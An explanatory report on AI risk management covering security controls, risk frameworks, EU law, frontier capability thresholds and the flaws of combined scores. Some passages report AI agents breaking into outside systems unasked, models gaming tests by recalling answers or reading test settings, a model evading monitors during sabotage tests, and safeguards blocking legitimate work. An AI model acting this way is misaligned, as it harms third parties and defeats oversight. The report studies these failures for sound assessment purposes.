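American federal agencies have to do this matching for large systems, and their security assessors may know little about AI. Kressel and colleagues at MITRE wrote *SAFE-AI* for them. It connects ATLAS to a catalogue the assessors already use, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which lists security controls for government information systems. The report identifies 100 of those controls that AI could affect.

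Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the model and the data. In a table with a row for each threat, they explain the concern, name the relevant controls for each element and describe the residual risk. Further tables give assessors questions to ask the system's owners.

The row for sensitive information disclosure covers much of the letting agency's problem, including prompts that cause a model to leak data from connected sources. Two controls, AC-04 and AC-06, appear under all four elements. AC-04 restricts where information may flow, and AC-06 gives each user or program only the access it needs. They closely match the agency's limits on outgoing addresses and on records. According to the residual-risk entry, complex systems may have leaks nobody has identified, so some continuous monitoring is necessary.

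Working through the elements can also reveal problems that the drawing missed. If the agency trained a model on its old emails, for example, Kressel and colleagues would advise it to treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone might be able to extract tenants' details from it. They also warn that buying an AI service doesn't transfer every control to the vendor. The vendor can protect its own servers, but only the agency can decide which tenancy records the agent may open.

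*SAFE-AI* helps an assessor choose controls and ask about them, but it describes residual risk in words and doesn't calculate how much a particular system has. Huang and colleagues try to get closer to the state of a real system by scoring each control from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and security scans. Their method then uses ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations to rate how feasible each attack remains, also from 0 to 3. The same evidence always produces the same rating, although people still have to decide which controls count towards which mitigation.

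The method was applied to five open-source AI projects, and the ratings were then recalculated as if selected controls were at full strength. In KServe, software for running AI models on servers, the number of attack techniques rated at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. But the worst remaining risk did not fall, because it depended on controls outside the selected group. An attacker needs only one open route, so someone approving a system should consider the worst route left as well as the number closed.

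### Possible attacks and likely ones

Huang and colleagues insist that their feasibility ratings are not probabilities, and the same caution applies to every entry in ATLAS. An entry shows that an attack can work somewhere, but its likelihood at the letting agency also depends on who would try it there and how often. A bank and a village library could use the same model and be vulnerable to the same technique, but the bank would attract far more criminals.

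ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique under the heading "technique maturity". The grade "feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting. The grades help a defender separate laboratory findings from attacks with stronger evidence behind them. They don't measure an organisation's maturity. They also don't show how often attackers use a technique, because criminals may have used it only once, against an unusual company.

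Similarly, the growth of the catalogue does not show how much danger has increased. It grew from 112 entries in September 2025 to about 170 in May 2026 because of new attacks, but also because of new research and more people sending in reports.

A top-ten list puts risks in order, so it seems to show how likely each one is. The order of the 2026 list is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti reports that 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incident data gave sharply different results for two risks.

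Prompt injection came first in the vote, but would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if victims rarely noticed or reported attacks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how many attempts the defences had stopped.

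Misinformation finished seventh because it ranked near the bottom of the vote, despite being near the top of the incident record. It would presumably have finished higher if incidents had counted for more. The voters work in security, which may be why they worry less about a failure that can happen without an attacker, though that is a guess.

Even a perfect industry-wide ranking of risks would be wrong for many individual systems. For the hospital's meeting-notes tool, which reads only what staff say to each other, misinformation probably matters more than prompt injection. If the letting agency's agent can send email to anyone, excessive agency may belong at the top of its list. A company that checks its system against the ten entries in order could spend most of its budget before it reaches the risk that matters most to it. Some developers try to solve this by giving each vulnerability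 a numerical score, but these scores also have problems.

### Harm without an outside attacker

The hospital's triage tool can misread a patient without any attack. A hiring tool could reject disabled applicants for years while every security control worked as intended. Huang and colleagues call the study of such unintended failures safety and distinguish it from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Kressel and colleagues leave fairness and reliability out of *SAFE-AI* because they don't consider them directly related to security, though they say a defence should cover accidents with consequences similar to those of attacks. A thorough threat model may therefore omit the most common way a system harms people.

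The boundary between attacks and errors isn't always clear. OWASP includes misinformation in a security list because an AI system can now act on a wrong answer. If an agent wrongly concludes that a tenant has moved out and emails his bank details to the new tenant, he suffers the same loss as if a fraudster had arranged it. Limiting the agent to addresses on file might not help, since the new tenant's address is one of them.

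An AI system can also take unauthorised action without a fraudster instructing it. For example, an agent taking a developer's test of hacking skills might break into another company's computers to look for the answers, although nobody told it to.

A threat model that lists only outsiders, or only people, would leave out the source of such an attack. OWASP's list for agents does include "rogue agents", but a team still has to put its own system among the possible attackers when it reaches the third step. In this example the harm comes from a test, so a threat model prepared for launch day would come too late. The developer needs one before the first test in which an agent has tools and any route to the outside world, and the drawing needs to include the test environment.

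For the letting agency, this means adding the model itself to the list of attackers and asking what the agent could reach if it did something nobody had asked for. The limit on outgoing addresses would stop an email to a stranger whether a fraudster's letter prompted it or the model produced it unprompted. The limit would fail if the agent could change its own permissions, so the owner should keep the password for those settings where the agent can't read it.

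## What do risk frameworks, legal categories and capability thresholds settle?

A letting agency that has finished its threat model knows how a fraudster could misuse its email agent and which controls guard against this. It still has to judge how much harm could follow, including harm from ordinary mistakes, and whether that is acceptable. Risk frameworks such as NIST's set out steps for making this judgement. The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into legal categories with different consequences. Frontier model developers test their models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. These approaches differ most in who decides how much risk is too much.

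### A process without a pass mark

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Under *Map*, the organisation describes the system's context and what could go wrong. Under *Measure*, it tests and tracks those risks, and under *Manage*, it decides what to do about them, including whether to go ahead.

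ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, adapts ISO's general process for managing risk to AI. An organisation sets the scope, context and criteria, then identifies the risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, evaluates them against its criteria and treats those that are too high. It consults people, monitors the results and keeps records throughout. "Evaluation" here means comparing a risk with a limit, whereas AI developers use the word for testing a model, which belongs to the analysis step.

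The two processes overlap heavily:

| NIST function | Nearest steps in ISO/IEC 23894 | What the letting agency would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, consultation, records | The name of the person who answers for the email agent |
| Map | Scope, context and criteria; identification | A description of the job, the people affected and the possible harms |
| Measure | Analysis | Test results and an estimate for each harm |
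| Manage | Evaluation, treatment, monitoring | A decision, a list of controls and a date for the next review |

NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, which records it under the Map function, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives no figure either. The ISO guidance is more detailed about what to consider. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), organisations should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. The last item addresses a weakness of the risk matrix, in which fifty low risks look no worse than one, but the organisation still has to work out the method itself.

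Two letting agencies could therefore follow every step, reach the same estimate of one successful fraud in nine years, and make opposite decisions. Critics can fairly object that no organisation fails such a process, because a careless company with a high tolerance can complete it as easily as a careful one.

The order of the steps matters because an owner who writes down her limit before she sees the test results can't quietly raise it afterwards to suit a launch date. A single limit from NIST would have to cover both meeting notes and emergency triage, and would probably suit neither. NIST instead supports "use-case profiles", which adapt the framework to a sector such as finance or healthcare. The tenants never see the limit, so neither writing it down early nor adapting the framework helps them.

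General-purpose models make the first step harder, because their developers can't describe every customer's context of use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards mainly address systems built for a narrow task.

### The UK government's version

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK government published on 8 September 2026, turns the general process into forms and scales for public bodies. A team works through questions in nine categories: finance, law, transparency, fairness, accountability, people's ability to contest a decision, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. It then scores each risk for likelihood and impact. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the impacts:

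| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Delay in access to a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

The risk score is the likelihood score multiplied by the impact score, and a team may weight it by how much a category matters to the organisation. Multiplying ranks can give very different risks the same score. A 4 per cent chance of losing £2 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 90 per cent chance of losing £5,000 scores 5 × 1 = 5, but the expected losses are £80,000 and £4,500.

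Suppose a public hospital in Britain uses the toolkit to assess its triage model. Over a year, the model is almost certain to rank some patients too low, so the likelihood is 5. Most of them would wait only a little longer, which is an impact of 1, but a few could die. The toolkit's table of impact levels covers downtime, money, staff turnover, complaints and media coverage, but not injury or death. If a man with a heart attack waited three extra hours, the table would count the wait as a "minor" service delay. The guidance does tell teams to consult experts about impacts they can't quantify, and any clinician would rate his death a 5.

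The team then has to combine the two outcomes, and the guidance allows it either to weight each one or to use the highest impact. If the team weights the short wait at 90 per cent and the death at 10 per cent, the impact is 1.4 and the risk score is 7. If it uses the highest impact, the score is 25, the maximum.

The organisation compares the result with its "risk appetite", the toolkit's term for how much risk it is willing to take. Risk appetite has five levels, from "averse" to "eager", and a department can choose a different level for each category. At the "cautious" level for harm to people, it accepts projects only if they have little chance of significantly affecting someone's well-being and the benefits outweigh the risk. The level descriptions don't include scores, so even if the departmental board has approved "cautious", someone below it still has to decide whether a score of 7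 is acceptable at that level.

Staff can then avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it or accept it. One suggested way to transfer the risk of poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the output at their own risk and must check it themselves. For the triage tool, that would move the blame to a nurse without making the patient safer. Ziosi and colleagues leave transfer and acceptance out of their review of safety measures because neither reduces harm.

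The toolkit is a starting point, and departments are meant to replace its sample appetite levels with their own. Its questions may be more useful than its scores. A team asked to explain how a patient could challenge the model's ranking may find that patients have no way to do so, and can fix that without agreeing on a score.

### What EU law sorts

Legislators can set a limit that an organisation isn't free to raise. The EU AI Act sets such limits according to how a system is used. It bans a few practices, such as inferring workers' emotions from their voices or faces except for medical or safety reasons. A use can count as high-risk either because the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, essential services and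 policing.

One company could use the same model in all of these ways:

| What the company does with the model | Legal category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Infers from recorded calls how its staff feel | Prohibited practice | The company may not do it, outside the exceptions |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Extensive duties for provider and deployer |
| Answers customers' questions | Transparency duty | Customers must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
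| Tidies the minutes of meetings | Minimal risk | No specific duties for this use |

For a high-risk system, the provider has to run a risk management process, check the quality of its data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure enough. The deployer has to follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before first using certain systems, public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

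If a deployer changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on these provider duties, which it may not have expected. For example, a hospital that formally turned its notes tool into a triage tool could take on the legal responsibilities of a software developer.

The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2026 Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital that starts using a triage tool in October 2026 therefore does so more than a year before those duties apply, although medical device and data protection law already applies.

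The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, but it mostly leaves providers and deployers to decide how much risk to accept in high-risk uses. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risk until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act gives no figure for "acceptable". Regulators can challenge the provider's judgement, and technical standards may limit its discretion. The deployer still has to decide whether a lawful system is worth using.

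The main criticism is that the categories are a poor guide to harm. An AI tool that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III, but the same entry exempts tools that detect financial fraud, even though a wrong fraud alert can leave a family without money for food. The letting agency's email agent is probably also outside the high-risk list, though it could reveal a tenant's address to a man who wants to kill her. By contrast, a village shop that uses AI to rank two applicants for a Saturday job is using a high-risk system.

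Defenders can answer that legal categories serve a different purpose. They let a company find out its duties before anyone has measured anything, and they prevent a vendor from escaping those duties by producing a favourable estimate. The Act is also somewhat flexible. A system for an Annex III purpose may be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The European Commission can also add new uses to the list. This is a good defence of the categories as law, but it gives a manager no reason to treat "not high-risk" as "safe".

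Sorting by purpose also works badly for a model that has no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That figure is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training, not what the model can do.

### If a model can do this, then these safeguards

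Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of the practices into law.

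Each capability threshold covers one type of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold and a more severe "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Ziosi and colleagues report in their comparison that OpenAI includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages disabled applicants for years would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

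### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (given extra protection by defenders), real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

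An ordinary test score could not settle this. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of those flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. In this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

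OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised the work for safety but offered no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

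Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra had crossed the threshold therefore depended partly on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many". OpenAI wrote those terms and decided how to apply them, and in this case it chose the more cautious reading.

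### Separate results, separate safeguards

OpenAI tested the other dangers too. For the biology tests at the Critical level, it also used a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Where both versions have a score, the table shows the better one:

| Danger and level | What the model had to do | Astra's score | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 36.4% |
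| Biology, Critical | Predict which altered virus shells will form properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology, Critical | Predict how changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Biology, Critical | Predict which animals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Biology, Critical | Predict how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| AI self-improvement, High | Fix real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 78% | Not stated, but higher |

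OpenAI treated the biology and cyber results separately. Astra missed all four Critical marks for biology in the table, but OpenAI did not relax any cyber safeguards as a result, and Astra's cyber result did not make it Critical for biology. OpenAI uses the biology results to decide on biological safeguards, and it was already preparing for a future model that might reach the higher level.

OpenAI calls these marks "indicative", says several were difficult to set and expects to change them. It set the marks for three of the four Critical-level biology tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an earlier protein test, in part because some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

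Because of the Critical cyber result, OpenAI had to protect Astra during development as well as after launch. It encrypted the model's files, monitored every task in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. For the release, it planned for the risk that criminals would use Astra to attack others and the risk that Astra would attack someone without being asked. In tests that tried to trick the models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also added a system that reads Astra's reasoning and stops actions that seem unauthorised.

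OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders later. A rating of "critical" in a risk matrix would not have produced this staged access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

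### Who decided that the safeguards were enough?

OpenAI's leadership determined that the company's safeguards were sufficient, after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. The public conclusion is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI lists the disasters it has in mind, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions, but gives no probability for any of them. An outsider therefore can't tell how much residual risk the company accepted.

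Some of the evidence also points in opposite directions. In a test with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and when testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra therefore seems less likely to misbehave, but its misbehaviour could be harder to catch. The threshold doesn't determine how to weigh these two changes against each other.

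The most obvious criticism is that a developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result, while billions of dollars depend on the release. Supporters can reply that thresholds don't require a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and that they take effect before anyone gets hurt. They can also point out that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The delay is evidence that a threshold can set a company back, but it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

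### Anthropic's separate verdicts

Anthropic divides the dangers differently from OpenAI. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) reports three assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", the danger that the model itself acts seriously against people's interests. It reports its cybersecurity tests separately. OpenAI's thresholds include cybersecurity, and OpenAI considers unauthorised action by the model partly under that heading. The same ability can therefore trigger formal safeguards at one company and appear only in test results at another.

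Anthropic also relies heavily on comparing new models with earlier ones. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its current safeguards. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves effort when the new model really is weaker, but later assessments may repeat any oversight in the first.

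The verdicts also depend on how hard the testers tried. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that card, objects to the weight Anthropic gave to experiments that the model failed partly because it sat idle for hours. thezvi argues that no sensible user would let an expensive experiment run that way, and that what matters is what a skilled person could get out of the model. This is a fair objection to a test of dangerous ability, because a failure is reassuring only if a determined user would fail too.

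None of these verdicts would settle whether the hospital should use a model for triage. A model can be far below every threshold for weapons and still drop the word "not" from a patient's description of his symptoms. A Critical cyber rating doesn't make a model worse at ranking patients, though the hospital should think carefully about which of its systems the model can reach.

### Where thresholds and standards part ways

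Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO/IEC 23894. They found differences at nearly every step:

| Step | Risk management standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A procedure for finding whatever is reasonably foreseeable | Usually a list fixed in advance |
| Setting limits | Based on consequences and likelihood | Based on descriptions of what a model can do |
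| Analysing risks | Several methods that complement each other | Mainly tests of the model |
| Reducing risks | General principles, such as making the design itself safe first | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and gradual release |

The second row matters most. American aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A capability threshold typically describes a frightening scenario without giving a frequency. Ziosi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether levels with similar names represent similar amounts of risk. Nobody has shown that a Critical rating for cybersecurity is as bad as a Critical rating for biology, even within one company.

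The developers are ahead in other respects. Some run a quick test for warning signs and do a full assessment only if they find any, a process general standards rarely describe. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, and some invite outsiders to attack their safeguards. Other frameworks treat context more as the standards do. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) takes into account where a model will operate and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do. For each of seven dangers, it sets a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable level.

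Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two traditions, particularly by tying every threshold to severity and likelihood. Several of them work for organisations that develop or promote standards, so the recommendation is not surprising. They also studied only published documents, some of which have since changed. Still, the gap they describe appears a year later in the Astra card, which contains detailed test scores but no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

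Developers have no record of past disasters to help them estimate how likely one is, and quantitative models of cyberattacks still rely heavily on expert judgement. A developer that waited for a reliable probability might release its AI model first and learn the probability only after people had been harmed. A developer that acts on the model's abilities alone can put safeguards in place sooner, but it can't say how much risk is left or whether one Critical rating is worse than another.

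## Can the separate results be added into one score?

A hospital that has assessed its triage tool may have a maturity level, a list of attack paths and an estimate for each harm. A board with little time to review these would probably like one number. Adding three ratings gives a meaningful total only if the ratings measure separate things, the steps on each scale have a known size, and a good result on one should make up for a bad result on another.

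### Counting the same evidence twice

A maturity level describes an organisation, a threat list describes attack paths and a risk rating describes outcomes. To add them, someone has to turn the threat list into a number, perhaps by counting the open paths or rating the worst one, and then reverse any scale on which a high score is bad. Suppose the letting agency does this and gets three scores out of 10, for readiness, resistance to attack and safety from harm.

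The first two scores help determine the third. If the agency trains the clerk who checks its email agent's drafts, its readiness improves. The fraudster's path also becomes harder, and the expected number of frauds falls, so one improvement raises all three scores. Compare this with limiting the agent to addresses on file, and suppose that either change would halve the expected number of frauds. With invented points, the scores might change like this:

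| Change | Readiness | Resistance | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the clerk | +2 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Limit outgoing addresses | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Training earns twice as many points as the address limit for preventing the same number of frauds. An owner who wanted a better score would choose training even if the address limit were cheaper.

Krisper points out that two strongly correlated factors provide little more information than one of them alone. Statistical tests can reveal this correlation when the factors are real measurements, but it is hard to detect in coarse ratings.

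Scoring what people need, not the ways of achieving it, helps prevent this. The UK civil service's Government Analysis Function recommends it in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which covers methods for comparing options on several criteria. For example, a team that wants more training capacity may score indoor and outdoor capacity separately, but should not also score the number of trainers, which is only one way to increase capacity. By the same reasoning, the clerk's training belongs in the estimate of harm.

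Some of an organisation's readiness may still be worth scoring separately. A well-run hospital will probably cope better with failures that nobody predicted, and no harm estimate includes those. But the separate score should leave out the practices that the harm estimate already covers.

### Averages that depend on the labels

Even without the overlap, the ratings aren't safe to average. Krisper explains why using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Ordinal scales, such as school grades, show only an order. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. On a *ratio scale*, such as weight or probability, it also makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Averages need at least an interval scale, but most maturity levels and risk ratings are ordinal.

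Suppose one system gets level 3 on both of two criteria, and another gets level 1 on the first and level 4 on the second. Krisper lists several ways in which people number the same five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Three of them give these averages:

| Numbers for the five levels | System rated 3 and 3 | System rated 1 and 4 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.5 | First system |
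| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 5 | First system |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 4.5 | Second system |

Both systems keep the same ratings throughout. The first two numberings agree because they space the levels evenly, while the third doubles the value at each level. The words "low", "medium" and "high" don't show which spacing is right.

Multiplying the numbers is no better. With levels numbered 1 to 5, a system rated 2 and 2 scores 4, and a system rated 1 and 5 scores 5. If the numbering starts at 0 instead, the same systems score 1 and 0, so their order reverses.

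Adding scores from different kinds of scale is also misleading because a simple total counts every step as one point. One step up the letting agency's severity scale means ten times the loss, whereas one step up a maturity scale might mean that managers have approved a policy.

The 2019 edition of IEC 31010 has a clause on *risk indices*, which are scores calculated from several ordinal ratings. In the simplest kind, people multiply the factors that increase risk and divide by those that reduce it. The standard says that "mathematical formulae cannot be applied to ordinal scales", but it still allows indices. It tells designers to try several formulas and check the results on a system they already understand well.

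That compromise is sensible because a formula with no mathematical justification can still make good predictions. The standard's examples include bush fire ratings and credit scores. A fire service can check whether more fires start on days with a high rating, and a lender can check who repaid. Nobody has a comparable record of AI deployments for testing a total for readiness, resistance and safety. According to the standard, an openly qualitative description is usually better where people don't understand the system well, because a number can make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

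### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose the hospital solves both problems. It limits the safety score to harm from ordinary mistakes, so that score no longer overlaps with the others, and it designs scales on which every point is worth the same. It then compares two triage tools. The hospital's staff already know tool A, but patients can easily trick it into moving them up the queue. Tool B is moderately good at everything.

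| Scoring rule | A: readiness 9, resistance 2, safety 7 | B: 6 on all three | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Half the weight on readiness | 6.75 | 6 | A |
| Half the weight on resistance | 5 | 6 | B |
| Half the weight on safety | 6.25 | 6 | A |
| Lowest score only | 2 | 6 | B |

In the middle three rows, each of the other two criteria gets a quarter of the weight. The hospital can therefore get any result it wants from the same scores by choosing the rule.

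Tool A can tie with B under equal weights because averages allow *compensation*, in which a good result on one criterion offsets a bad one on another. An average maturity score can hide a missing emergency plan in the same way. Compensation is reasonable for some choices. For example, a slightly slower tool might be worth having if it is much cheaper. But staff familiarity with tool A doesn't make the tool harder to trick, so it is a poor reason to overlook the low resistance score.

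A weight sets an exchange rate between criteria. When readiness has half the weight and resistance a quarter, one extra point of readiness makes up for the loss of two points of resistance. The right exchange rate depends on what a point represents on each scale, as well as on which criterion is more important.

For example, the assessors might decide that no working hospital deserves less than 5 for readiness, and compress the old scale from 0 to 10 into the range from 5 to 10. Tool A's 9 becomes 9.5 and B's 6 becomes 8. With equal weights, the two tools were tied, but now A averages 6.17 and B averages 6.67. Neither tool has changed, and the new scale is as evenly spaced as the old one. To restore the tie, the assessors would have to double the weight on readiness relative to the others.

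### When a weighted sum is valid

A weighted sum can be a sound way to combine criteria, but only if the criteria don't overlap, equal steps on each scale are equally valuable, and the weights express exchange rates that the decision-maker accepts. A person's preference on one criterion must also not depend on the values of the others, a less obvious condition that IEC 31010 states for weighted sums, weighted products and a related method that compares criteria in pairs.

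Decision theorists call this *preferential independence*. A weighted sum of three or more criteria also requires it for trade-offs, meaning that the amount of one criterion someone would give up for another must not depend on the level of a third.

The condition can fail for adoption, which MITRE's maturity model treats as a sign of progress. Using a triage tool in more hospitals helps more people if the tool ranks patients well, but harms more people if it ranks them badly. Whether more adoption is good therefore depends on the tool's safety, and no fixed weight for adoption can be right in both cases.

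The letting agency has a similar problem in deciding whether to train its clerk. Suppose it receives 20 emails a year with hidden instructions, the clerk misses 20 per cent of the bad drafts that result, and each successful fraud costs £5,000. Training would halve the share she misses and cost £500 a year.

| Share of hidden instructions the model follows | Yearly loss without training | Yearly loss with training | Saving | Worth £500? |
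|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | Yes |
| 1% | £200 | £100 | £100 | No |

A weighted sum would give the training the same number of points in both rows, so the training would appear worth paying for in both or in neither. Calculating the expected loss gives the right answer in both rows, because it multiplies the chance that the AI model obeys by the chance that the clerk misses the result. The international standard says to use a different kind of model where preferential independence doesn't hold. Controls that guard the same path will often break this condition, because each is worth less when the other works well.

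### Combining rankings instead of scores

If the numbers are so doubtful, the hospital could drop them and only rank the tools on each criterion. Suppose it has three tools, X, Y and Z:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | X | Y | Z |
| Resistance | Y | Z | X |
| Safety | Z | X | Y |

Preferring whichever tool wins on more criteria can produce a cycle. X beats Y on readiness and safety, Y beats Z on readiness and resistance, and Z beats X on resistance and safety. Whichever tool the hospital picks, another one beats it on two of the three criteria.

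The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it isn't just a fault of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that combines several people's rankings into one. With criteria in place of people, they become:

| Arrow's condition | What it requires |
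|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | A tool that ranks higher on every criterion ranks higher overall |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion settles every comparison on which it separates two tools |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two tools depends only on how each criterion ranks those two |

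Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives, even though each condition seems mild. Counting wins violates the second condition, as the cycle shows.

The *Borda count*, which gives points for each place, breaks the last one. A tool might get 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. In the example, all three tools tie on 3 points. Suppose Y's vendor improves its training course and Y overtakes X on readiness. Y rises to 4 points, X falls to 2 and Z stays at 3. Z now ranks above X, although every criterion still ranks those two against each other as it did before.

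The hospital could also rank the tools by safety and use the other criteria only to break ties. This breaks the non-dictatorship condition. Even a tiny gain in safety would then outweigh any saving in time or money, though the approach may sound attractive for a medical tool.

### Does a theorem about voters apply to criteria?

Researchers disagree about this. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes the disagreement in two fields that seem unaware of each other's debate. In the philosophy of science, Samir Okasha treated accuracy, simplicity and other virtues of a scientific theory as if they were voters, and concluded that Arrow's result threatens rational choice between theories. In engineering, Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued that the theorem doesn't apply to design. Engineers nearly always want less of something, more of it or an amount close to a target,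 so Scott and Antonsson thought the rankings would be too regular to cause trouble.

Gaertner answers with four designs of increasing power, judged on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost:

| Criterion | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Weight (less is better) | a, b, c, d |
| Power-to-weight ratio (more is better) | c, b, d, a |
| Cost (less is better) | d, a, b, c |

Each criterion gives an ordinary ranking, yet a beats b on two of the three criteria, b beats d on two, and d beats a on two. Criteria can therefore produce the same kind of cycle as voters' rankings.

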